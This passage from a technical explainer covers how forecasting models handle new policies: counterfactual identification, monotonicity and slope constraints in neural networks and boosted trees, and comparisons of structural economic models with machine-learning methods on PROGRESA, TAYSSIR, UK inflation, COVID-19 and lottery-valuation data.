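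Braun and colleagues applied the test to a trial of HIV treatments, comparing 532 patients who received one drug with 522 who received two. The outcomes were two immune cell counts after 20 weeks, and the background characteristics were the same counts before treatment. Patients can be ranked on two outcomes in more than one way, so they tried three standard generalisations of rank preservation.

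All three models passed the test. A version that reversed one component of the noise for one of the treatments failed, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The three models that passed still gave different predictions for individual patients, but their differences were too small for the test to detect. It could not reliably distinguish models that differed by a rotation of less than about 15 degrees. A correct model may also fail the test if the background characteristics affect the outcome directly.

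### When the effect of the noise changes direction

Tan and colleagues studied systems that violate rank preservation. When a robot touches an object, the same small disturbance can push the object in opposite directions, depending on the point of contact. Similarly, a region's unrecorded dependence on cars might raise its income while fuel is cheap and lower it under a fuel tax.

Their alternative has two conditions. First, in any fixed context, such as a given policy, each value of the noise must produce a different outcome, so that the noise can be inferred from the outcome. The outcome may rise with the noise in one context and fall in another. Second, if two models fit the data equally well, the correspondence between their noise values must be the same in every context. Tan and colleagues prove that two such models then imply the same answer to every counterfactual question.

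The theorem depends mainly on the condition on rivals, which the data can't confirm. Models A and B both satisfy the condition on outcomes and fit the same trial, but U in one model corresponds to U in the other without the programme and to −U with it. Whenever noise is continuous, an analyst can construct such a rival by reversing the ranks under one policy. The theorem therefore helps only if the analyst has a reason beyond the data to exclude these rivals.

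#### Results in simulations and robot tasks

Tan and colleagues built CausalInverter, a method that learns a direction for the noise in each context. They compared it with a model that requires the outcome always to rise with the noise, in 108 simulated settings where they knew the true counterfactuals. The table gives the average squared error.

| How the noise acts | Monotone model | CausalInverter |
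|---|---|---|
| Same direction in every context | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Direction switches at a threshold | 0.729 | 0.161 |
| Direction changes through a smooth function of the context | 0.593 | 0.096 |

When the direction varied, CausalInverter identified it correctly about 97% of the time. Some settings used symmetric noise, where the data alone may not be enough to identify the direction. Part of this success may therefore come from how closely the method's structure matches the simulated mechanisms.

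Another simulation varied how often the direction was reversed. Reversals in about 7% of cases raised the monotone model's error from 0.001 to 0.354, so even rare reversals can make individual predictions much less accurate. CausalInverter's error was only slightly lower, at 0.290. It helped much more when the two directions were about equally common, with an error of 0.206 compared with the monotone model's 1.046.

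The robot tasks gave mixed results. In one, a simulated robot tried to open a door, and the methods had to predict whether different movements would have succeeded. CausalInverter was right in all 32 cases, but so were two ordinary neural networks, one of them a transformer. When Tan and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, CausalInverter was right 96% of the time, compared with 55% for the transformer and 71% for another type of network. They did not include the other network with a perfect score in the repeated test.

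In a box-pushing task, where reversals were less common, CausalInverter was right in 56% of cases and a simple linear model in 75%. For both tasks, Tan and colleagues used a simplified version of their method, a regression with 190 parameters for the door and 714 for the box. They compared it with general-purpose predictors, not with a monotone counterfactual model. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the theoretical conditions caused the improvement on the door.

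Tan and colleagues knew the correct answers because a simulator can replay the same episode with the same hidden disturbances and a different action. A policy analyst cannot observe the same person's year both with and without a training programme, and so has no paired outcomes from which to learn when the noise changes direction.

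## How are constraints built into learning algorithms and checked?

The city can work out by hand what a constraint implies for three counts and one fare, but a model with dozens of inputs needs a learning algorithm that applies the constraint automatically. Programmers build constraints into algorithms in two ways. A *hard constraint* limits the algorithm to functions that have the required shape. A *penalty*, or soft constraint, lets the algorithm produce any function but adds to the error that training minimizes when a slope has the wrong sign.

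### Networks with non-negative weights

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through an activation function. If no weight is negative and the activation function never falls as its input rises, then raising an input to the network can never lower the output. If the outcome should fall as an input rises, as bus trips should when the fare goes up, the programmer enters that input with a minus sign. The guarantee covers every possible fare because it follows from the formula rather than the data.

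The difficulty is choosing the activation. A ReLU unit is convex, and adding or chaining convex rising functions gives another convex function, so a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only produce convex curves. The bus city might not notice this restriction, because a convex curve fits its three counts exactly. But the forecast for $3.00 would then have to be between 74 and 86 thousand trips, the range that convexity gave earlier, so the city would have unintentionally ruled out a collapse in ridership above $2.50.

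Programmers therefore often used activations with an upper and a lower limit, such as the sigmoid. With enough units, these networks can approximate any monotone curve within the range of the data. Outside that range, their predictions flatten, because a sum of bounded terms is bounded. For example, one sigmoid unit can fit the three bus counts almost exactly, but its predictions level off at 68 thousand trips. It predicts about 78 thousand at $3.00 and 68 thousand at $10.00.

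Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that monotone networks do not need this limit. A ReLU is flat on the left and rises without bound on the right, while its mirror image, −ReLU(−x), rises on the left and is flat on the right. Chaining the two can produce a step, and sums of steps can approximate any rising curve. A network that alternates between the two functions needs only three hidden layers to do this. Ordinary ReLUs with only non-positive weights have the same effect if the number of layers is even, because each layer reverses the direction and the reversals cancel out.

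Their preferred design allows weights of either sign:

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

Here σ is the activation, W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns that fall into a rise, so neither term can fall. On five standard datasets, this design did at least as well as every other monotone method in the comparison.

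The new networks can continue a trend beyond the data, but monotonicity does not determine which trend, so the forecast for $3.00 could still be anything up to 86 thousand trips.

### Lattices and trees

A *lattice* is a table of predicted outcomes at chosen input values, and the model interpolates between the entries. To make it monotone, the training algorithm keeps neighbouring entries in the right order. This sets only an upper limit on an entry beyond the data, such as one for $3.00, which can take any value no higher than the entry for $2.00. Tables also grow quickly with the number of inputs, and ten inputs with five values each would need almost ten million entries. Deep lattice networks combine many smaller tables instead, but they still need many parameters to perform well, according to *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020).

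Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. If every tree is monotone, so is the sum. The obvious way to make a tree monotone is to reject any split that puts the higher prediction on the wrong side, but this is not enough. Suppose another city has these noisy counts, in thousands of trips:

| Fare | Count | Tree that only rejects wrong splits | Tree with limits on each branch |
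|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $1.50 | 84 | 84 | 88.5 |
| $2.00 | 90 | 90 | 88.5 |
| $2.50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The tree first splits the fares at $1.75, and the averages, 92 below and 85 above, are in the right order. It then splits each half, again in the right order. But its prediction still rises between $1.50 and $2.00, because those two fares are in different branches. Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025), in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, explain that XGBoost, a popular boosting program, prevents this by tracking the lowest and highest values allowed in each branch. In the last column, the limit is 88.5, halfway between the two averages. Such limits can introduce large biases in deep trees, but boosting uses shallow trees, and later trees correct much of the error.

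A monotone tree still predicts a constant beyond the highest observed fare. The constraint has no effect there because there are no splits for it to reject.

### Where penalties fail

A penalty changes what the algorithm minimises during training:

prediction error + λ × average of (wrong-signed slope)²

Slopes with the right sign count as zero, and λ sets how heavily violations weigh. The average is usually taken over the training data, so the penalty can miss violations elsewhere. For the bus city, the quadratic from earlier, 122 − 26 × fare + 4 × fare², has a slope of −18 at $1.00, −14 at $1.50 and −10 at $2.00. All three have the right sign, so the penalty is zero however large λ is, even though the curve turns upwards at $3.25.

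The programmer can also apply the penalty at fares the city has never charged, because calculating a slope does not require an observed outcome. Liu and colleagues apply it at 1,024 points drawn at random from the whole permitted input range at each training step. If that range extended to $6.00, the penalty would apply to the quadratic's upturn. But the trained model can still violate the constraint between the sampled points, or where a violation reduces the fitting error by more than it adds in penalty.

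Models trained without a constraint often violate it. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, 2020) trained ordinary neural networks to predict cars' fuel economy, which should fall with weight, engine size and power. For as many as half of the cars, they could find a change in these inputs that moved the prediction in the wrong direction. Across their four datasets, the share was as high as 98%.

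### Verifying an ordinary network

A programmer can also train an ordinary ReLU network and then prove that it is monotone. The network with one bend from the earlier comparison is

trips = 116 − 16 × ReLU(fare) + 4 × ReLU(fare − 1.5)

Each unit is either on or off, and the slope is the sum of the terms from the units that are on. It is −16 up to $1.50 and −12 above that. The second unit alone would give a slope of +4, but the first unit is on at every fare where the second is on. The network is therefore monotone, even though it would fail a check of its individual weights.

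Real networks have too many combinations to list, so Liu and colleagues use *mixed-integer linear programming* to search for the worst slope that any input can produce. If that slope has the right sign, the network passes. If not, they multiply λ by ten, retrain the network and check again. Verification took less than four seconds for a layer of 100 units, but exact solutions become impractical with around a thousand. For deeper networks, they check two layers at a time, which can reject a network that is monotone as a whole.

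The proof covers only the range of inputs the programmer chooses. Suppose the bus network had a third term, 20 × ReLU(fare − 2.5). It would fit the three counts just as well, but trips would rise by 8 thousand for each dollar above $2.50. This network would pass a search of fares up to $2.00 but fail one that went up to $4.00.

Sivaraman and colleagues instead correct a network's predictions as it makes them. For the bus quadratic, their method could replace each forecast with the lowest forecast at that fare or any lower fare, so it would predict about 80 thousand trips at every fare above $3.25. In their tests, such corrections had little effect on accuracy. But the corrected curve is monotone only because it is flat where the original rose, and there is no evidence that ridership would level off there.

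### Limiting direction and slope together

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, combine monotonicity with a Lipschitz constraint. They start with a network g whose output can change by at most λ per unit of any input. To enforce this, they scale down the weights during training so that the layers together can't amplify a change by more than λ. They then add a linear term for each input that should raise the outcome:

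f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of those inputs)

The slope of g stays between −λ and λ, and the linear term adds λ, so the total slope is between 0 and 2λ. For bus trips, the city would subtract the linear term instead. With λ = 10, predicted trips could never rise with the fare and could fall by at most 20 thousand per dollar. Any such network that fits the counts must predict between 66 and 86 thousand trips at $3.00, the same range the two constraints gave earlier.

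Scaling down the weights to limit a network's slope can make the network too rigid. With a slope limit of 1, ReLU networks can't even fit |x|, because each unit passes on no change over half of its range. Kitouni and colleagues instead use an activation that sorts its inputs in small groups, which reorders them without shrinking them.

They tested the design on data from y = log(x) plus noise that grew with x. In some samples they left out the highest values of x, and in others a stretch in the middle. Beyond the data, the ordinary networks mostly followed the noise in the last one or two points, and some turned downwards. The constrained networks kept rising or stayed level, even when the last points trended downwards. This shows that the constraint prevents false downturns, but not that the forecasts are accurate, because the true slope, 1/x, keeps shrinking while the constraint allows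 anything from a flat line to a steep rise.

The method was developed for an experiment at CERN's particle collider, which has to select in real time which collisions to record. An ordinary network learned to reject particles that travelled unusually far before decaying, since most such cases in its training data were background. But these cases could be signs of an unknown particle, so to keep them, physicists required the score to rise with distance.

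### Signed effects in a model of UK inflation

At the Bank of England, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger (2025), in *Blockwise Boosted Inflation*, used monotone trees to forecast UK consumer prices. Theirs is a *block-additive model*, which divides the inputs into groups, fits separate trees to each group and adds up the results:

inflation = 2% + trend + global demand + domestic demand + global supply + domestic supply + error

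The 2% is the Bank's inflation target. The model has 54 monthly indicators, which can interact within a block but not across blocks. Each round of training adds one small tree per block, in random order.

The sign constraints help separate demand from supply. Strong retail sales may mean that people want to buy more, which raises prices, or that shops have more to sell, which lowers them. Retail sales therefore appear in both domestic blocks, but can only raise inflation in the demand block and only lower it in the supply block. Commodity prices appear only in the supply block and can only raise inflation. A simpler version with no sign constraints and all activity indicators in one block missed the fall in demand during the 2008 financial crisis.

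However, these constraints don't fix the overall effect of an indicator that appears in two blocks. Suppose a rise in retail sales adds 0.3 points to inflation through demand and subtracts 0.2 through supply. Adding 0.5 and subtracting 0.4 would give the same forecast, so the division between the blocks depends on the other indicators and on how the model is trained. When Buckmann and colleagues trained some blocks before others, the blocks trained first received larger contributions, although the timing of their ups and downs stayed similar.

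Buckmann and Potjagailo stress that machine-learning models with such constraints are still predictive, reduced-form tools. Lucas's argument still applies to them. If a new monetary policy changed how people form expectations, the size of the effects could change even if every sign stayed correct.

### Learned rates in a model of COVID-19

Google's COVID-19 model has a stronger structure. Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021), in *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, started from a standard epidemic model, which moves people between groups such as susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. In simplified form, the number of new infections each day is

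contact rate × infectious people × susceptible share of the population

Instead of fixing the contact rate, the model learns it from inputs such as mobility, weather and government restrictions:

contact rate = σ(constant + sum of weight × input)

Here σ is a sigmoid that keeps the rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the sum in brackets is −1.4, which gives a contact rate of 0.198. With 10,000 infectious people and 90% of the population susceptible, there are about 1,780 new infections a day. If closing schools has a weight of −0.5, closing them lowers the rate to 0.130 and new infections to about 1,170 a day.

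Arık and colleagues used a penalty, not a hard constraint, to make restrictions lower the contact rate:

(sum of negative mobility weights, ignoring the minus signs) + (sum of positive restriction weights)

This avoids the main weakness of penalties on slopes. Each weight is the same for all inputs and the sigmoid always rises, so a weight with the right sign has the right effect everywhere, including outside the support. But the penalty does not guarantee the right sign, because a weight can keep the wrong one if this improves the fit enough. An automatic search chose the penalty's strength to minimise error on recent held-out data.

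Governments impose restrictions when infections are rising, so a model without the sign penalty might estimate that restrictions spread the disease. With the penalty, when the model predicts fewer infections under restrictions, the direction of the effect is partly an assumption, and only its size comes mainly from the data.

#### How accurate were the forecasts?

For eight weeks from mid-November 2020, the model's daily forecasts for the following 28 days were published, and Arık and colleagues later compared them with the outcomes. The table shows the average error in national totals.

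| Forecast | United States (%) | Japan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New deaths over the 28 days | 7.1 | 28.8 |
| All deaths since the pandemic began | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| New confirmed cases over the 28 days | 18.6 | 26.7 |

Total deaths since the pandemic began are much easier to predict, because most of them had already happened. On that measure, the model had a lower average absolute error across US states than 32 of 33 other models, though the difference was statistically significant for only 13.

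We can learn little from these results about the effect of restrictions. The model was retrained every day, so it could follow the epidemic even if it misestimated the effect of a restriction. Replacing constant rates with learned ones improved the death forecasts by only 1.6% (± 2.9 percentage points), while a change to the training procedure improved them by about 35%.

Arık and colleagues also tested the effect of restrictions more directly. They reran old forecasts, replacing the restrictions the model had expected with those that governments actually imposed. This reduced the errors on all but one of the dates they tried, which suggests that the estimated effects were useful. But the researchers call the test only a partial solution, since nobody observed the same state without its restrictions. Their uncertainty ranges for forecasts with and without an intervention often overlapped.

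### Checks before the policy changes

A forecaster can test a constrained model in several ways before a new policy takes effect, but each test misses some kinds of failure.

**Holding out the edge of the data.** The city can fit its models to the two lower fares and predict trips at $2.00, where the true count is 86 thousand. A straight line gives 84 thousand. A decision tree gives 92 thousand because its predictions stay flat beyond the fares it was fitted to. The city can also use this test to reject a constraint. A count well above 92 thousand at $2.00 would have given it reason to doubt that trips always fall as the fare rises.

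The test can't detect a change in how riders respond beyond the last observation, such as a switch to cycling above $2.50. It also covers only a 50-cent change, while the planned rise is a dollar. If the city sorts its records by fare instead of by date, it learns little about how riders react when a fare changes.

**Testing on earlier policy breaks.** The city can instead fit the model only to records from before it raised the fare from $1.50 to $2.00, then predict the months that followed. This test includes riders' reactions and anything else that changed at the time. But the city has raised its fare only twice, and a model that predicted ridership well after those rises may fail after a different kind of change. In France, for example, mobility data improved predictions much less during the energy savings of 2022 than during the lockdown. An earlier break also stops being an independent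 test if an analyst uses it to choose the best of many constraints.

**Comparing constrained and unconstrained fit.** If a constraint makes the fit to old data clearly worse, either it is false somewhere in the observed range or the method is too rigid, like a ReLU network with non-negative weights on a curve that isn't convex. If the fit is equally good, the constraint is consistent with the old data but may still be false for inputs outside them. For example, the day-care centres in Haifa charged no fine for lateness on any day in their earlier records, so a model in which fines reduce lateness would have fitted those records just as well as one in which fines increase it.

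The comparison can even make the wrong model look better, as the Bank of England's results show. The table gives forecast errors divided by those of a simple model based on inflation's recent values, so lower is better.

| Months ahead | Plain boosting, 2000–2019 | Signed blocks, 2000–2019 | Plain boosting, 2020–2024 | Signed blocks, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
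| 6 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A forecaster choosing a model at the end of 2019 to predict six or twelve months ahead would have chosen plain boosting, but the model with signed blocks did better through the pandemic and the energy crisis. Blocks without signs did about as well as plain boosting in those years, so the improvement probably came from the signs and the separation of demand from supply.

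The later period covers only five years, and the differences at twelve months were not statistically significant. Both models were retrained every three months, so they could learn from the new conditions. Yet the model with signed blocks underpredicted the surge in inflation, and its typical twelve-month error rose from about 3.1 to 5.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that its trees, although monotone, could not extend the effect of supply disruptions beyond the levels in their training data.

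## Do structured models predict new policies better than unconstrained ones?

The Bank of England's comparison can't separate the effect of any one policy from everything else that happened between 2020 and 2024, but a randomised trial can, because it shows how similar people behaved without the policy. In 1997, Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school, and chose at random which villages would receive the payments first. Economists have since used the trial to check forecasts made without any data on families who received the money.

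### A subsidy that no family had received

PROGRESA paid families for each child who attended at least 85% of school days. Payments rose from 70 pesos a month in grade 3 to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in grade 9, and total benefits came to about a quarter of the average family's income. In the trial, 320 villages received the programme from autumn 1998 and 186 served as controls.

Schools charged no fees before the programme, so the data contained no variation in fees from which to estimate the effect of a subsidy. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, instead used the wages children give up by attending school, which differ from family to family.

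Suppose a family has an income of 12,000 pesos a year and a child who could earn 8,000. The table shows how much the family can spend in each case.

| Family | Child works | Child attends school |
|---|---|---|
| Income 12,000, child's wage 8,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| The same, with a subsidy of 2,000 | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| Income 14,000, child's wage 6,000, no subsidy | 20,000 | 14,000 |

The subsidised family faces the same choice as an unsubsidised family with 2,000 pesos more income and a child who could earn 2,000 less. If the data include such families, an analyst can predict the subsidy's effect from their behaviour.

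Todd and Wolpin illustrate the idea with a simple model in which parents value a year of school at α pesos, plus a random amount ε that differs between families. The child attends if α + ε is greater than the wage w. If ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

share attending = Φ((α + b − w) / σ)

where b is the subsidy and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a certain value. With α = 6,000, σ = 4,000 and w = 8,000, 31% of children attend without a subsidy and 50% attend with a subsidy of 2,000. Since b and w appear only as a difference, data on families with different wages are enough to estimate α and σ.

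This works only if parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages. That assumption can fail, as with the fine in Haifa, because a payment may also change what people believe or feel obliged to do. Todd and Wolpin mention a rival model by Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago that lets subsidies and wages have different effects, but estimating the difference requires data on subsidised families.

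The full model is much larger. Each year, a couple decides whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will attend school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. The parents take into account how each choice affects later years, and they can't save or borrow. The model has three types of household, which differ in how much they value schooling, among other things.

Only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay, so Todd and Wolpin also had to estimate what the others could have earned. They did this partly from the distance to the nearest city, which they assumed affects wages but not how parents value schooling. They compared predicted and actual wages for just 163 working children, and the predictions were about 10% too high for boys and 28% too high for girls.

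### Predicted and measured effects

Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to families in the control villages and to families in the other villages before the payments began. They chose some of its formulas for their fit to these data, so a good fit to the same data would have been weak evidence for the model. The subsidised families provided an independent test.

The trial gives three estimates of the subsidy's effect, by comparing attendance in the subsidised villages with attendance in the control villages, with attendance in the same villages a year earlier, or with both (difference-in-differences). The table gives the range of these estimates. The predicted effects are also ranges, because Todd and Wolpin calculated them for three groups of unsubsidised families.

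| Children | Attendance with subsidy, actual (%) | Attendance with subsidy, predicted (%) | Measured effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 71.4 | 72.3 | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 71.6 | 72.9 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
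| Girls 13–15, behind, finished primary school | 51.5 | 58.7 | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys 13–15, behind, finished primary school | 58.3 | 66.7 | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

For girls aged 12 to 15 as a whole, the model predicted both attendance and the effect of the subsidy well. For boys, it predicted attendance well but overestimated the effect. It forecast that 77.1% of subsidised boys would attend and that the subsidy would account for 12.1 points of this, which implies that only 65% would have attended without it. In the control villages, 72.5% of boys attended. The model's underestimate of attendance without the subsidy almost cancelled out its overestimate of the effect.

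The trial's own estimate for boys is imprecise. The difference in attendance between the 262 subsidised boys and the 182 boys in control villages has a standard error of about 4 points, even before allowing for similarities among children in the same village. Todd and Wolpin restricted their sample to families without land. When they included families with land, the measured effect for boys was larger and close to that for girls, so the model's error for boys may be smaller than the one in the table.

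#### Subsidies that the trial did not test

An accurate structural model can also compare policies that no trial has tested. The table gives some of Todd and Wolpin's predictions for families with access to a programme from the day they marry.

| Programme | Extra years of school per girl | Cost per family (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| Original subsidy | 0.54 | 26,096 |
| Payments doubled | 1.01 | 59,956 |
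| Grades 6 to 9 only, with payments 43% higher | 0.68 | 25,193 |
| Bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9 | 0.21 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year, whether or not children attend | 0.12 | 237,000 |

Moving the money from younger to older children increases the gain by about a quarter at a similar cost, because almost all younger children attend anyway. Paying families without requiring attendance has little effect, because it doesn't make school cheaper relative to work.

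The trial provides no direct evidence for these predictions, and the errors for boys are a reason for caution. The model also holds children's wages fixed. If wages rose by 25% because fewer children were looking for work, the predicted gain from the original subsidy would fall by 15% for girls and 31% for boys.

### Five algorithms and the same trial

Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, tested five standard algorithms on the same trial: two single decision trees (CART and C4.5), two methods that combine many trees (a random forest and AdaBoost), and LASSO, a linear regression that drops inputs with little predictive value. Chen trained them on the control villages in both years and the other villages in 1997. None of these families had received a subsidy, so the forecasts for subsidised families in 1998 were predictions under a policy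 absent from the training data.

Chen compared the forecasts for eight groups of children, the six in the earlier table plus girls and boys aged 6 to 11. The third column, calculated from Chen's results, leaves out the two smallest groups, the children aged 13 to 15 who were behind but had finished primary school.

| Method | Average error, eight groups (points) | Average error, six groups (points) | Largest error (points) |
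|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and Wolpin's model | 2.76 | 1.08 | 8.4 |
| CART | 2.53 | 2.22 | 5.7 |
| C4.5 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 6.7 |
| LASSO | 2.31 | 2.02 | 4.0 |
| Random forest | 2.18 | 2.70 | 5.8 |
| AdaBoost | 2.15 | 2.47 | 5.4 |

All five algorithms had a lower average error than the structural model, but only because of the two smallest groups. In the other six groups, the structural model's average error was about half that of the best algorithm. The samples also differ slightly, because Chen kept some families that Todd and Wolpin had excluded.

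Chen concludes that Lucas's critique may matter little in practice for programmes like PROGRESA. But the comparison measures how well models predict attendance, and the results for boys show that a model can do that accurately while misjudging the effect of the subsidy. The subsidy could change the algorithms' predictions only through parents' income, because the inputs didn't include the wage a child could earn. The algorithms therefore couldn't distinguish a payment for attending school from an unconditional one, which Todd and Wolpin's model predicts would have a much smaller effect.

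The two single trees' forecasts did not change with the subsidy. CART used six inputs, none of them income, so it would have made the same forecast for a subsidy of any size. Its forecast was close to actual attendance under the subsidy because it already predicted too much attendance without one. For children aged 12 to 15 in its training data, its forecasts were between 3.9 and 9.5 points too high. The subsidy then raised actual attendance towards those forecasts.

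The random forest and AdaBoost may have responded to the extra income. We would need their forecasts for the same children with and without the subsidy to find out, but Chen does not report these.

Assuming that the subsidy has no effect means predicting that subsidised children will attend school at the same rate as unsubsidised children in the same year. In Todd and Wolpin's sample, this forecast has an average error of 5.1 points across the eight groups, nearly twice that of their model. For boys alone, its average error is 2.8 points, slightly below the model's 3.0. The trial is therefore a much harder test of forecasts for girls.

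#### Simulating families from marriage

The algorithms did much worse when Chen simulated each family from the year of marriage, a period of 8 to 38 years. Each simulation started with little more than the couple's ages and how far they lived from a school and a city. The model then predicted income, births, school failures and attendance year by year, using each prediction as an input to the next. Each algorithm's largest error in attendance was between 22 and 39 points. In Todd and Wolpin's long simulations, no error was larger than 11 points.

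Chen's comparison makes the structural model look even better than this, because it lists the model's one-year forecasts instead of its long-run ones for two of the three groups of families.

Chen attributes the algorithms' errors to poor predictions of income, pregnancy and school failure. Only about 13% of the couples had a pregnancy in a given year, so a model that never predicted one would be right about 87% of the time, but its simulated families would have no children. The structural model restricts what families can choose and how those choices depend on each other, which limits how far such errors can accumulate.

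These simulations show that structure can help when a forecast has many steps and little data to start from. But they provide no evidence about new policies, because the families being predicted had no subsidy and were also in the training data.

Older comparisons are mixed too. Todd and Wolpin cite a 1992 study by Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise of a firm that offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. A structural model fitted to data from before the offer predicted departures better than a standard statistical model. Michael Keane and Wolpin studied young men's careers in 1997, in a setting with no policy change. They found that their structural model was better at forecasting white-collar employment but worse at forecasting blue-collar employment.

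### From Mexico to Morocco

A government without a trial of its own can use results from another country or build a model from its own data. In *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019) compared these approaches for TAYSSIR, a Moroccan programme that also paid families for school attendance. They gave each method the full results from Mexico and data on some Moroccan families without grants, then used it to recommend which Moroccan children should receive a grant. They scored the recommendations using Morocco's own randomised trial.

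The score accounts for the cost of the grants, which also go to children who would have enrolled anyway. For children aged ten or over, a year's grant costs about as much as 0.15 years of school are worth, by the researchers' estimate. A grant therefore benefits a group if

0.85 × (enrolment with the grant) − (enrolment without it) > 0

In Mexico, the subsidy raised enrolment among 14-year-old boys from 60% to 74%, so the result is 0.85 × 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.03, and the subsidy is worth paying. Among 10-year-old boys, enrolment rose from 96% to 97%, and the result is −0.14 because nearly all the money goes to families whose sons were already in school.

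The methods were:

- **Age and sex averages.** This method assumes that the grant has the same effect in Morocco as in Mexico on children of the same age and sex.
- **A causal forest.** This is a version of the random forest for estimating how effects differ between people. It also used the Mexican results, but with many more characteristics, such as parents' education.
- **A flexible structural model.** It treats a grant as a rise in family income and a fall in the child's wage, like Todd and Wolpin's model, but lets the data determine the shape of the relationship between these and enrolment.
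- **A dynamic structural model.** It uses fixed formulas for parents' preferences, and parents take future years into account.

The table gives the net benefit of each recommendation compared with that of the age and sex averages, in percentage points of enrolment.

| Method | Children offered a grant (%) | Difference in net benefit (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex averages | 13 | 0 | – |
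| Dynamic structural model | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Causal forest | 38 | −1.8 | 0.9 |
| Flexible structural model | 45 | −4.6 | 0.9 |
| Grants for everyone | 100 | −6.5 | 1.0 |

Gechter and colleagues suspect that the causal forest learned details of how Mexico ran its programme that did not apply in Morocco. The forest has safeguards against fitting noise, but these don't screen out real patterns that exist only in Mexico. The flexible structural model tended to overestimate effects in both directions, probably because its estimated curve was too erratic. Its economic assumption about grants and wages was not enough without a tighter restriction on the curve's shape.

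The dynamic model's good score is weaker evidence of its accuracy. The policy based on it would have given grants to almost nobody, which was close to the best choice because the programme was barely worth its cost for any group of children. A model that predicted no effect would have scored about as well.

The ranking also depends on the government's aim. When the methods ignored costs in choosing whom to treat, the causal forest did slightly better than the age and sex averages (1.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8). Gechter and colleagues call their results preliminary because they cover only one pair of countries, although the team had prepared data for seven programmes.

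### How well models of risky choices transfer

With only one or two trials, a good forecast may be luck. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared models across many more groups of people, though it did not study a policy change. It used 44 samples from 14 papers. Participants had stated the guaranteed amount of money they valued as much as a given lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10.

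They compared two economic theories with two flexible algorithms, a random forest and a kernel method. In *expected utility theory*, people weight the value of each prize by its probability, and one parameter describes how much they dislike risk. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which has four parameters, also allows people to treat gains and losses differently and to give some probabilities too much or too little weight.

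When Andrews and colleagues trained the methods on a sample of people and tested them on held-out data from the same sample, both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 samples. Prospect theory's average error, however, was only 6% above the random forest's. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, cites work in which algorithms also outperform classic economic models at predicting bargaining outcomes and people's future jobs and wages.

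Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one sample and used it to predict another. The *transfer error* is the average error on the new sample. Because some people's choices are harder to predict than others', they also calculated

normalised transfer error = transfer error / lowest error of any method fitted to the new sample itself

If a model's average error is $6 and that of the best method fitted to the new sample is $3, the normalised transfer error is 2. Across all pairs of samples, the 5th percentile was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest. The 95th percentile was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. So the two did equally well in favourable cases, but the forest's worst errors were much larger. If a new sample comes from the same population of samples as these 44, each model's normalised transfer error has at least an 81% chance of falling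 between its two percentiles.

Tuning the algorithms by cross-validation within the training sample made them transfer worse than using their default settings. Training on three samples instead of one reduced the gap between the algorithms and the theories.

#### When everyone sees the same lotteries

When Andrews and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples from 30 countries that used nearly identical lotteries, the ranges of transfer errors were almost the same for every method. Prospect theory kept some advantage on the normalised measure, though a smaller one than before. This suggests that the random forest does not transfer badly mainly because it learns the peculiarities of the people in its training sample.

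In a simplified version of their example, we fit a decision tree and expected utility theory separately to a single observation, that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3.

| Lottery | Actual value | Expected utility | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 50% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Same lottery, different people | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| New lottery: 10% chance of $20, otherwise $10 | $11 | just under $11 | $3 |

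In the second row, the lottery is the same but people value it differently, which is mechanism change. Both methods are wrong by $1, so the theory does not help. In the third row, the input is outside the support, but people's attitude to risk is about the same. The theory gives a good forecast because it relates one lottery to another, while the tree repeats the only prediction it has learned.

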